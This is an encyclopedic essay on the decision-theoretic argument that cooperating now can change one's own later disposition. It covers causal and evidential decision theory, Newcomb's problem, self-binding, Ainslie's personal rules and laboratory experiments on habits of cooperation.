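# The self-modification argument for cooperation in decision theory

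## The argument and the decision theory it relies on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The self-modification argument in decision theory is that an agent who could gain by letting another party down in the current encounter may still have a selfish reason to cooperate. Cooperating now can make the agent more likely to cooperate later, and people often treat reliable cooperators better than opportunists. The benefits of being reliable may outweigh what the agent gives up by cooperating now.

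A disposition here is a tendency to choose in a certain way in a class of situations, such as returning favours. Self-modification means changing one's own disposition, preferences or decision procedure. Carry-over is the effect of cooperating in one setting on the chance that the same agent cooperates in another. The argument does not rely on sympathy or duty, so if it is sound, it should persuade even a follower of causal decision theory, which recommends against cooperating whenever only the present encounter matters.

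### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of such an encounter is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the prison story for an audience of psychologists.

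Each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, but only their order matters. Each cell of the table lists your own payoff first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

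If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it "strictly dominates" cooperating. The other player can reason the same way. If you both act on this reasoning, you each get 1, although you would each have gotten 2 if you had both cooperated.

If the same two people play repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, and that alone may sustain cooperation. The self-modification argument does not depend on such rewards and punishments, because today's choice affects later encounters through the agent's own character. The partners in those encounters may be strangers who never heard of the choice.

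### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists rank acts by expected utility. To calculate it, they multiply the value of the act's outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then add up the products. The probabilities must depend on the act in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing.

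Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that is the best news about how things will turn out. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states, U is the value of the outcome, and P(S | A) is the probability of the state on the supposition that one learns that A occurs. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best. In the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed, a different probability takes the same place:

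EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

A > S stands for the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain". If the act has no influence on the state, the probability of this conditional equals the probability of the state, however strongly act and state are correlated. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes one formula for both evidential and causal decision theory, with a blank for the probability, which shows that the theories differ only in which probability they use.

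CDT recommends defecting in a single dilemma. The players are in separate cells, so your choice has no influence on the probability p that the other player cooperates, and CDT uses the same p for both acts. Cooperating has an expected utility of 2p, and defecting has an expected utility of 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is therefore better by 1 for any p, even if you are certain that the other player will cooperate.

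EDT gives the same advice to strangers whose choices are unrelated, but the theories disagree when the players resemble each other. Suppose you face a psychological twin, who makes the same choice as you with probability r. For EDT, the expected value of cooperating is 2r, and that of defecting is 3 × (1 − r) + 1 × r, or 3 − 2r. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when r exceeds three quarters. A causal decision theorist replies that your cooperation is evidence of your twin's cooperation but does not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperation here "auspicious but not efficacious".

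Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this conflict in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. In Newcomb's problem, you see a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, then under EDT taking the opaque box alone is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under CDT you should take both, because the contents are already settled and, whether the opaque box is full or empty, you get $1,000 more than you would by taking it alone.

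The prisoner's dilemma with a twin is a Newcomb problem for each player, as Gibbard and Harper observed in 1978 and David Lewis in 1979. The twin's choice corresponds to the prediction because it determines whether you get the large sum, while defecting adds the small sum either way.

Ellery Eells disputed the claim that EDT recommends taking one box. He argued in the early 1980s that an agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already has all the evidence that its choice could supply about the prediction. The probability of a full box is then the same on either act, so EDT also favours taking both boxes, according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. How far this argument succeeds depends on how well agents know their own beliefs and desires before they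 choose.

The self-modification argument does not depend on resolving that dispute. It relies on the effect of a choice on the person who makes it, an ordinary causal effect that the calculation for a single dilemma leaves out.

### Three claims

David Hume described two neighbours who grow corn. One crop is ripe today, the other will be ripe tomorrow, and both farmers would profit from working together on both days. The farmer with the later crop would have to help first. He expects that his neighbour won't help him once her own harvest is in, so he doesn't help her, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. With the payoffs above, both farmers end up with 1. If he could see that his neighbour was the sort of person who returns help, he would help her, she would help him, and both would get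 2.

A defender of the self-modification argument advises the neighbour to become that sort of person, and to start by cooperating on occasions when she could get away with defecting. Three separate claims lie behind the advice:

- The carry-over claim: cooperating now changes the agent's later disposition, so that it becomes more likely to cooperate in other settings.
- The payoff claim: an agent with this disposition does better over time than an agent without it.
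- The action claim: when the time comes to act on the disposition, and defecting would pay more, it is still rational to cooperate.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If Hume's neighbour makes herself a reliable helper in a district where nobody can tell reliable helpers from the rest, the carry-over claim is true of her but the payoff claim is false. Many causal decision theorists would accept the payoff claim and deny the action claim. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, they can consistently hold that a rational person who has time to prepare should cultivate a disposition to take one box, but that taking one box is still irrational once the boxes are on the table.

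A defender of the argument can show that cooperating today is rational using just the carry-over claim and the payoff claim, which together imply that cooperating today has good effects. The action claim is relevant to whether the later acts of cooperation are also rational, or whether the agent has merely arranged, for good reasons, to behave irrationally.

The carry-over claim is psychological. Two bodies of work bear on it: the theory of personal rules, on which people treat one choice as a precedent for later ones, and laboratory experiments on habits of cooperation. Three cases test the payoff claim. The first is David Gauthier's constrained maximizer, an agent who cooperates with those it expects to cooperate. It tests the claim because its success depends on how well others can read its disposition. The second is Newcomb's problem when the agent knows of the problem in advance, and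 the third is an agent who expects to deal with copies of itself and can choose a new decision procedure beforehand. The action claim is at issue in two other cases. In Derek Parfit's story, a stranded hitchhiker's rescue depends on a promise that he will later gain nothing by keeping. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays people for intending to drink something unpleasant, whether or not they go on to drink it.

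### When cooperating now pays

A small illustrative model shows how carry-over and payoff combine. Cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises by d the probability that the agent will have a cooperative disposition afterwards. The agent then goes through n further encounters. In each one, an agent with the disposition forgoes k by not defecting, and the disposition raises the partner's chance of cooperating by a. The agent gains b if the partner cooperates.

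In each later encounter, then, the disposition brings in ab and costs k, a net gain of ab − k. Over n encounters the gain is n × (ab − k). Cooperating now secures that gain only with an extra probability of d, so it pays by CDT's own standard if

d × n × (ab − k) > c

The prisoner's dilemma above supplies three of the values. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so c and k are both 1. The other player's cooperation raises it by 2 whatever the player does (from 0 to 2, or from 1 to 3), so b is 2. If partners read the disposition well, with a at 0.9, and there are ten later encounters, the disposition gains the player 0.8 in each encounter and 8 in all. If cooperating now raises the chance of acquiring the disposition by 0.2, the expected gain is 1.6 against a loss of 1, so cooperating is worthwhile. An increase of only 0.1 gives an expected gain of 0.8, which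 is less than the loss. The break-even increase is 0.125. With an increase of 0.1, an agent would need at least thirteen later encounters to come out ahead.

Cooperating now is never worthwhile if ab is below k, which with these payoffs means that a is below one half. At a = 0.4, for instance, an agent with the disposition loses 0.2 in every encounter, and a longer future only adds to the loss. The argument is still weak when a is just above one half. At a = 0.6, the gain is 0.2 per encounter, so over ten encounters cooperating now is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of having the disposition by more than 0.5, which is a lot to expect from one act.

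With the stronger carry-over of 0.2, cooperation also becomes the dominant choice. Adding the expected 1.6 to today's payoffs for cooperating gives 3.6, compared with 3 for defecting, if the other player cooperates, and 1.6, compared with 1, if the other player defects. A critic can fairly object that once all its effects are counted, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for this agent, so nobody has shown that cooperation is rational in a true one. A defender can accept this, because her point is that encounters that look like prisoner's dilemmas, judged by their immediate payoffs, often have further effects on the people in them.

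The model depends heavily on the assumption that d measures a causal effect. People who cooperate today may well cooperate next month because they were already cooperative, in which case today's choice reveals their disposition without strengthening it. Under CDT, d is then zero, however strong the correlation. Under EDT, the correlation may still count in favour of cooperating, at least for an agent who is unsure of its own character. By CDT's standard, the carry-over claim therefore needs evidence that a change in behaviour in one place produces a change in another, and evidence that cooperative behaviour is stable over time does little to support it.

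The model also assumes that an agent with the disposition gives up k each time. If the agent treats every later encounter as a fresh choice and applies CDT to it, it will defect and keep the extra 1. Partners who can predict this will not respond to the supposed disposition, and a drops to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about players whose intentions are visible to others, because nobody has reason to rely on an intention that a player would gain by ignoring. Peter Danielson avoids this by asking how one would design a player with a fixed procedure for dealing with different opponents, instead of asking what a player should intend. An agent that already exists and wants the benefits of a fixed procedure has to bind itself by fixing its later conduct now, so that its conduct no longer depends on what it would judge best later.

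### Two senses of binding

Meacham points out that "being able to bind oneself" can mean having extra options or having extra willpower. An agent with extra options can perform, besides the ordinary acts, a "binding act" for any plan it likes, which leads to the same outcome as following the plan. If the agent's future choices are pictured as a branching tree, a binding act lets it skip to the end of any branch. Meacham also allows partial binding acts, which cut off some branches and leave the rest open. For example, a farmer could bind herself now to return any help she receives and leave her other choices open. An agent with extra willpower has only the ordinary options, but it always carries out the plan it makes.

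An agent who follows CDT or EDT benefits only from the extra options. Meacham illustrates their value with a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her and each piece is worth its share of that, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. She believes that her decisions about the pieces are independent of one another. Whatever she does about the others, accepting the current piece adds a little to her total. Under both theories, she should therefore accept every piece, which leaves her at −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could commit to taking only the first hundred pieces and keep almost the whole value of the apple.

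Willpower would not have saved Eve. If she follows her theory when she plans, she carries out the plan and loses the 10 as before. If she plans to stop after a hundred pieces, her theory still requires her to accept the next one, so she can keep to the plan only by ceasing to follow the theory. Philosophers disagree about whether such losses count against the theory or only show how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. The answer depends on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle.

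The same holds for cooperation. An iron will doesn't help a causal decision theorist in later dilemmas, because as long as the agent follows CDT, it will plan to defect in them. It needs to do something now that will settle, or at least influence, what it does later. If the carry-over claim is true, cooperating today is such an act, but it is weaker than Meacham's binding acts, which fix the outcome, because a single act of cooperation only shifts a probability by d.

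### Binding from outside and changing oneself

The classic example of binding is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing but knew that their song would lure him into danger, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas for release. Jon Elster built a general account of commitment on such cases. As Verbeek (2007) states it in *Rational Self-Commitment*, an agent commits itself when it acts now to reduce its later options, and when this act is easier and less demanding than resisting temptation unaided.

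Economists had come to the subject by studying preferences that change over time. In a mid-1950s paper, Robert Strotz described precommitment as a strategy for people who foresee that they will abandon their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who wants to save for retirement but, each time a contribution is due, prefers to spend the money. She can sign up for automatic deductions under a scheme that penalizes withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. She remains free to spend the money, but the penalty and notice period are enough that she no longer prefers to.

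Thomas Schelling applied the idea of binding oneself to dealings between people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he remarked that the right to be sued is valuable because nobody would lend money to a person who could not be held to a debt. He also argued that being obviously rational can be a disadvantage in a conflict. Parfit illustrated this with a story. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man expects the robber to kill them all anyway to get rid of the witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short while, and begins to rave that he loves his children and that the robber should please kill them. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive.

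Ulysses changed only his circumstances, so he still wants to steer towards the Sirens and strains against the rope. The man with the safe took a drug that changed how he chooses, so he no longer has to be restrained. An agent who comes to cooperate through carry-over is like him, though the change is slower and milder. This kind of change needs no courts, penalties or ropes, so it can help where none exist. However, a change of character is much harder to verify than a rope or a contract. In the model, poor visibility means a low value of a, and the disposition leaves the agent worse off when a is below one half.

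Some philosophers think that a decision can bind the agent by itself, with no device and no change of character. Scott Shapiro holds that a genuine decision removes the rejected option, so that someone who has decided to go straight home can no longer stop at the bar. Verbeek objects that deciding would then cure every weakness of will, and that nobody could make a genuine, rational decision and fail to carry it out. He thinks the option stays open, but the decision gives the agent a reason not to take it. The person on the way home has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make at the door of the bar, under pressure and with his friends calling. Critics call this bootstrapping, since the agent seems to create a reason merely by deciding. Verbeek accepts the description but does not think it is fatal to his view.

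His defence does not transfer easily to the prisoner's dilemma, because a would-be cooperator expects no lapse of judgement. When the time comes, it will see as clearly as it does today that defecting yields 1 more, so it cannot dismiss that judgement as likely to be mistaken.

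## Personal rules: one choice as a precedent for later ones

A person who struggles with temptation expects her judgement to change. Her later self is also a partner she can't leave, because any plan that runs over several weeks depends on what she chooses on later days. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, based a theory of willpower on the interactions between a person's successive selves. In his theory, one act of restraint makes further restraint more likely, which offers a mechanism for carry-over from one choice to later ones.

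### How a person comes to be in a dilemma with herself

In standard economic models, people discount the future exponentially, which means that each day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Ainslie thinks that people discount hyperbolically. The value of a reward then drops steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. The simplest formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience.

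Suppose a writer can spend an evening drinking, which is worth 60 to her, or stay sober and do a good day's work, which is worth 100 but comes a day later. Let k be 1 per day. Ten days ahead, the drinking is worth 60/11, or 5.5, and the work is worth 100/12, or 8.3, so she plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drinking is worth 60 and the work only 50, so she drinks. Her preference switches half a day before the first glass. A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes someone like the novelist John Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them in the afternoon. An exponential discounter who halves the value of a reward for each day of delay would also drink, but she would have planned to do so all along, because the ratio of 60 to 50 is the same at every distance.

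Now suppose the opportunity recurs every five days, and the writer considers tonight's choice together with the next four. The table shows how much the writer values each combination tonight, after discounting.

| | Later selves stay sober | Later selves drink |
|---|---|---|
| Stay sober tonight | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| Drink tonight | 93.0 | 82.1 |

Tonight's self gains 10 by drinking, whatever the later selves do, but she prefers five sober evenings to five drunken ones. She ranks the outcomes as a player in the prisoner's dilemma does, and if the series continues, each later self will face a similar payoff table.

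A personal rule, such as "I don't drink on working nights", changes the comparison. Under the rule, she treats tonight's choice as a precedent and expects her later selves to do what she does now. Only two cells are then relevant, and 83.0 is better than 82.1. An exponential discounter would gain nothing from such a rule, because she prefers the drink on each occasion and therefore prefers the whole series. Hyperbolic curves stay relatively high at long delays, and Ainslie (2012) argued in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that distant rewards can therefore still motivate a person to predict her own conduct and form what he calls self-enforcing contracts between her successive selves. He also argued that this requires no separate faculty of will.

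The precedent has to be strong, though, because five sober evenings are better than five drunken ones by only 1. Tonight's self should drink if doing so lowers the later selves' chance of staying sober by less than 0.91. With ten later occasions instead of four, this threshold falls to 0.59. Personal rules therefore work best for people who expect to face the same temptation for a long time.

A known end to the series also creates a difficulty. The last self has no successor to influence, so she drinks. If the self before her foresees this, she can't influence anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self, including tonight's. To avoid this conclusion, a defender must assume that the series has no definite end or that it is uncertain how the later selves will choose.

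In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether people connect their choices in this way. For each participant, they found a smaller sum that the person preferred today to a larger sum in six days, but not when both were ten days further off. They then offered the choice again, truthfully telling participants that it would recur in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and that they could choose differently each time. A third of the participants switched to the larger, later sum. When the experimenters added that today's choice was the best indication of later ones, 46 percent switched, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. When participants had to choose once for the whole series, 84 percent switched. Evidently, many people prefer taking the larger sum every time to taking the smaller one every time, but don't treat today's choice as settling the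 later ones.

### Nozick on principles

Nozick took up Ainslie's work in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), 24 years after he published Newcomb's problem. On his account, a principle groups an action with others of the same kind, so that one action stands for the rest. A dieter with no principle compares the pleasure of one snack with its tiny effect on her weight. If she adopts the principle of never eating between meals, this snack stands for all of them, and she decides whether to eat it as if their combined effect on her weight depended on this choice.

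He also proposed that an act can have "symbolic utility", a value that comes from what the act stands for and not from what it causes or indicates. He would rank acts by a weighted sum:

DV(A) = W₁ × CEU(A) + W₂ × EEU(A) + W₃ × SU(A)

DV is the "decision value" of the act, CEU and EEU are its expected utilities under CDT and EDT, and SU is its symbolic utility. The weights reflect how confident the agent is in each consideration. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating may stand for being a cooperative person, and this symbolic utility may outweigh the gain from defecting.

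A causal decision theorist can accept some of this without adopting the formula. If a person cares about what her acts express, cooperating gives her something she values that the original payoffs didn't include. But this makes cooperation worthwhile for her even if she never meets anyone again, so it doesn't support the carry-over claim. That claim requires that eating one snack make her more likely to eat the others, not just that it stand for them.

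Principles also raise the problem of how to group actions. For example, the same drink can count as a drink on a working night or as a drink on an old friend's birthday. A person who wants to drink can usually find a principle that permits it. Her choice sets a precedent only if she will later classify it the same way.

### A model in which the later self reads the act

Ainslie left it rather unclear why a lapse today should make another more likely tomorrow. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, offered an explanation based on memory. In their model, a person doesn't know how strong her will is. She discovers it briefly when she resists a craving, but later she can't recall how strong the craving felt, so she judges her willpower from what she remembers doing. To support the assumption that people forget how strong a craving felt, they cite studies in which people's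 memories of pain differed from what they had reported at the time.

The model covers two days. Each morning the person either gives in at once or attempts restraint. If she attempts it, she faces a craving in the afternoon and either perseveres or gives up. The following example figures satisfy the model's conditions. Giving in at once is worth 4, but in the morning it feels like 8. Attempting restraint and then giving up is worth 6. Persevering involves a discomfort of 4 and brings later benefits of 14, for a net value of 10. The craving exaggerates the discomfort, which feels like 5 to a strong-willed person and 9 to a weak-willed one.

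On the second afternoon, no later choices are at stake. Persevering brings 8 more in later benefits than giving up, which is enough for the strong-willed person but not for the weak-willed one. On the second morning, the person doesn't know which type she is. If p is her estimate of the chance that she is strong-willed, attempting restraint is worth 10p + 6 × (1 − p) to her. This equals 8, the felt value of giving in at once, when p is one half, so she doesn't attempt restraint if her self-confidence is below that level.

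A weak-willed person therefore has an extra reason to persevere on the first afternoon. If she gives up and remembers it, she will conclude that she is weak-willed and give in at once the next morning. That is worth 4 to her, while attempting restraint and failing would be worth 6. Persevering now gains her 8 directly and protects another 2. The total of 10 exceeds the felt burden of 9, so she holds out. If she might forget a lapse, the extra 2 is multiplied by her chance of remembering it, and she perseveres only if that chance is above one half. Bénabou and Tirole use the same reasoning to explain why people keep diaries of their lapses or put spending money in labelled envelopes.

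This argument assumes that she starts with p of at least one half. If she is weak-willed, starts at 0.4 and is sure to remember a lapse, she perseveres only two thirds of the time. If she always persevered, she would learn nothing about her will from a success and would be too discouraged to try the next day. When she perseveres two thirds of the time, a success raises p to exactly one half, and she then tries again half the time.

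In both cases, the act has an ordinary causal effect. It leaves a memory, the memory changes what her later self believes, and the belief changes what she does. CDT counts the extra 2, like the direct benefits, because the act causes it, even though the strength of her will is the same throughout. So carry-over can happen even when an act doesn't alter a person's underlying character. It may be enough that she draws a conclusion about her character and acts on it.

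The model also implies that enforced good behaviour creates no precedent. If her parents or her employer force the person who starts at 0.4 to persevere on the first day, she learns nothing about her will. Her estimate stays at 0.4, and on the second morning she gives in at once. For the self-modification argument, this means that cooperating under a contract may do little to make someone more cooperative after it ends. Compulsion could still form a habit, since a habit need not depend on what people infer about themselves, and laboratory experiments on cooperation are relevant to that possibility.

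### When the act is only a signal

The act may also be only evidence of a fixed trait. In *Self-signaling and self-control*, Prelec and Bodner (2003) define a self-signalling action as one that a person takes to get good news about her disposition or prospects, even when the action doesn't affect them. Their clearest example is a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, who told some participants that people with a certain inborn heart condition tolerate cold water better after exercise, and told others that they tolerate it worse. Participants held a hand in cold water before and after a minute on a treadmill, and most lasted longer or shorter the second time, depending on which change suggested a healthy heart. Most were unaware of trying to influence the result.

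Staying in the water longer could not improve anyone's heart, so under CDT a participant who wants a healthy heart has no reason to endure the cold. But enduring it does cause the relief of expecting a long life. Prelec and Bodner call this kind of feeling, the pleasure or pain of learning something about oneself, "diagnostic utility" and add it to the utility of the outcome. A causal decision theorist who cares about how she feels can do the same.

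Prelec and Bodner show that such a signal can have value even to someone who knows why she sent it. In their example, Tom is tempted by a casual sexual encounter. The strength of the temptation is the sum of his lasting appetite for such things and the attraction of this occasion. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and Tom knows neither. The encounter has a fixed downside, and Tom would rather find out that his appetite is low.

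Suppose the cost is two thirds and Tom gives diagnostic utility the same weight as the outcome. If he didn't care what his choice revealed, he would give in whenever the temptation exceeded two thirds, which happens 78 percent of the time. Because he does care, he gives in only when it exceeds 1, which happens half the time. At that threshold, abstaining implies an average appetite of one third and giving in implies two thirds. When the temptation is 1, this difference of one third exactly makes up for the missed encounter. The motive to look good to himself still makes Tom abstain more often, even though he allows for it when he infers his appetite from his choice.

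He can't raise his opinion of himself on average. Half the time he infers one third and half the time two thirds, so his average estimate is one half, which is correct. If he overlooked his own motive and took his restraint at face value, his average estimate would be about 0.39, which is too flattering. Prelec and Bodner suspect that this kind of error is common.

In their model, Tom forgets each choice before the next one, because otherwise a lifetime of evidence would outweigh the information in any single act. They concede that this is a simplification, and point out that people often judge themselves too much by their latest performance. But if Tom can't remember tonight's restraint, he can't respond to it later, so it does nothing to make him restrained next month. His case therefore supports the carry-over claim only if he remembers his choices.

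How much he learns from having abstained depends on what he remembers. If he remembers that he abstained in order to impress himself, he can discount the signal without ignoring it. If he also remembers exactly how strong his appetite was, he learns nothing more from the act. Bénabou and Tirole's explanation also requires people to forget exactly how hard it was to resist. A weak-willed person who could recall the felt cost of 9 would know on the second morning that she was weak-willed, whatever she had done. Knowing this in advance, she would have no reputation to protect on the first afternoon and would give up.

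### "One last time, and then I'll stop"

Tonight's self does best if she drinks tonight and stays sober on all later occasions. This outcome is worth 93.0 to her, 10 more than staying sober throughout. An opponent of the self-modification argument can therefore recommend defecting now and binding oneself to cooperate later. Between people, the same plan would be to cheat today's partner and become trustworthy tomorrow.

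A forum post on Ainslie's theory, *On Defecting On Yourself*, describes a sober alcoholic who considers a final binge before he cleans up for good. The plan would give him nearly all the value of a sober life plus tonight's drink. But if he drinks, he has less reason to believe that he will stop tomorrow, because he will be much the same person then and can make the same plan again. If he drinks in early January, despite the fresh start of a new year, he is unlikely to stop on an ordinary day.

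The plan doesn't need to be very reliable, however. If the writer would drink on all four later occasions unless she reforms, a 9 percent chance of reforming is enough to make one last drink worthwhile for tonight's self. With ten later occasions, the chance must be about 41 percent. The rival plan is therefore a serious objection when few occasions remain, and the precedent must then be nearly decisive to defeat it.

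It is stronger still if she has a separate means of binding herself. Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* gives the examples of betting a colleague a large sum that one will finish a task on time and of tearing up a cinema ticket. If the writer can arrange something similar for less than 10, and it is sure to work, she does better by drinking tonight and binding herself tomorrow. She is unlikely to refuse tomorrow, because the next temptation will be days away, and at that distance she prefers to stay sober. Likewise, an agent that can change its own disposition at will can defect first and change afterwards. However, the writer preferred to stay sober until half a day ago, and could have used such a device then if one existed. The fact that she is still free to drink tonight suggests that she doesn't have one.

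The later selves may also have reasons of their own to cooperate. Gold retells an example by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin about a person who must skip one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and each Saturday she gives double weight to that evening's film. If she wrongly expects to keep to her plans, she sees the first film (6 against 5) and plans to write the report the next week. She does the same in the second week (10 against 8) and the third (16 against 13), so she misses the best film. If she foresees her bias, she still goes out in the first week but stays in during the second. She knows that if she went out in the second week, she would also go out in the third, and she would rather miss a film she now values at 10 than one worth 13.

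For the second person, "not this week, but next week" is a sound plan. The approaching deadline gives her a reason to stay in during the second week, whatever she did in the first. The alcoholic has no such deadline, and next week he will have as much reason to postpone as he has now.

So the rival plan fails when the agent has no other way to influence its later behavior and an exception now weakens the rule enough. The second condition doesn't always hold. *A Response to Prelec* discusses an ex-smoker considering a single cigarette. Smoking it has good consequences but is a bad sign. CDT recommends smoking it if it really will be the only one, but if it makes the next one more likely, its consequences are worse than they looked.

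Gold offers a different account of why a person might reject the last drink. She applies to a single life the theory of team reasoning, in which members of a group ask "What should we do?" and then each do their part. Someone who identifies with herself as a person over time chooses the best overall pattern, which includes staying sober tonight because each good day's work is worth more than each evening's drinking. She doesn't need to treat tonight's choice as a precedent or worry about later lapses. This may describe willpower well, but a causal decision theorist who considers only tonight's act and its effects has no reason to start reasoning as a team. Team reasoning also differs from the ability to stick to a plan, which some philosophers call resolute choice and which the toxin puzzle tests. If the writer stays sober tonight because she already identifies with her later selves, her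 restraint need not make them more restrained.

### What rules cost

A rule strong enough to prevent exceptions will sometimes prevent justified ones. Bénabou and Tirole extend their model by letting the difficulty of restraint vary from day to day. The best rule is then often to persevere on ordinary days and give in when restraint is unusually hard. A confident person can keep to this flexible rule only if she can later tell real hardship from an invented excuse. Otherwise, a weak-willed person starts to excuse herself on easy days, and a strong-willed person may persevere when she shouldn't, for fear of looking weak to herself.

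They use this result to explain the behaviour of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. A person with low confidence in her will may treat every small decision as a test of it and practise more restraint than is good for her. Being aware of the motive doesn't protect her. Prelec and Bodner find that people who discount their own good behaviour have to behave better and better to prove anything, and so drift towards rules with "always" or "never" in them. A compulsive hand-washer is sure that his hands are dirty if he skips a wash, but washing them doesn't make him sure that they are clean. Some people guard against their own thrift. In a 2002 study by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson, about a quarter of the participants chose a luxury such as a massage as their lottery prize over cash of equal or greater value, and explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on things like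 rent.

Rules are also fragile. The weak-willed person keeps going on the first afternoon because she expects that a lapse would lead her to stop trying, so if she does lapse and remembers it, she stops. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues called this pattern "lapse-activated snowballing" and argued that campaigns demanding total abstinence can backfire because a minor breach destroys a person's confidence. After a lapse, she would be better off forgetting it, but if she had expected to forget it, she would have had less reason to resist.

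The same trade-off applies to a rule's scope. Since willpower matters in many activities, Bénabou and Tirole expect success or failure in one to affect a person's confidence in others. A resolution to stick to all one's choices raises the stakes of each one, but a single failure can then undermine the rest. Some people therefore accept that they are hopeless at, say, exercise, so that their failures there don't affect their work. Ainslie calls such areas "lapse districts". An agent who hopes that one act of cooperation will make it more cooperative everywhere can't easily set up such districts, because its plan depends on treating very different encounters as tests of the same trait. If the plan works, a single betrayal may also make the agent less cooperative in all of them.

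## Laboratory experiments on habits of cooperation

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who are forced to behave well learn nothing about their character from it, but they might still form a habit. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning people to an environment that rewards cooperation or one that doesn't, then observing how both groups treat strangers when cooperating brings no reward. Random assignment separates the effect of practice from the effect of dispositions people already had.

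### Practice in repeated dilemmas

Peysakhovich and Rand ran two experiments of this kind at Harvard in 2012 and a third online, and reported all three in *Habits of Virtue*. In the first stage of the Harvard experiments, participants played prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. After each round, a pair had a fixed probability of playing again; otherwise, both players got new partners.

In the "long" games, the probability of another round was 7/8, so a pair could always expect seven more rounds. Players earned 4 units each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained 1 unit immediately but risked losing 3 units in each of the seven expected later rounds. In the "short" games, the probability of another round was only 1/8, and a player who defected against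 a cooperator earned 6 units. Defecting then gained 2 units and risked only 3/7 of a unit, so no threat of retaliation could make cooperation worthwhile.

The first experiment had 96 participants. They cooperated in 71 percent of rounds in the long games and 15 percent in the short ones. After about fifty rounds, they all made the same set of anonymous, one-off decisions about money:

- In the dictator game, one player divides 100 units with a passive recipient.
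- In the public goods game, four players each decide how much of 100 units to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally.
- In the trust game, one player can hand 50 units to another. The experimenter triples the sum, and the receiver decides how much to return.
- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 100 units, and both get nothing if the other refuses.

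The table shows the average share that participants transferred, except in the row on handing over money, which shows the share of participants who did so.

| Decision | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Contribution to the common pot | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Money returned in the trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Handing over money in the trust game | 54.6% | 46.2% |
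| Offer in the ultimatum game | 38.3% | 35.0% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one for handing over money. Averaged over the five decisions, participants transferred 10 percentage points more after long games. The clearest effects were in the top three rows, where a purely selfish player would give nothing.

Players of the short games expected less money back in the trust game, but lower expectations of other people can't explain their smaller gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no decision. They might still have thought that the recipients, who had been through the same first stage, were selfish and deserved little. In the online experiment, which had 237 participants, Peysakhovich and Rand therefore used recipients who had not played the dilemmas, and told the dictators so. Dictators still gave 27.4 percent after the cooperative treatment and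 16.5 percent after the short games.

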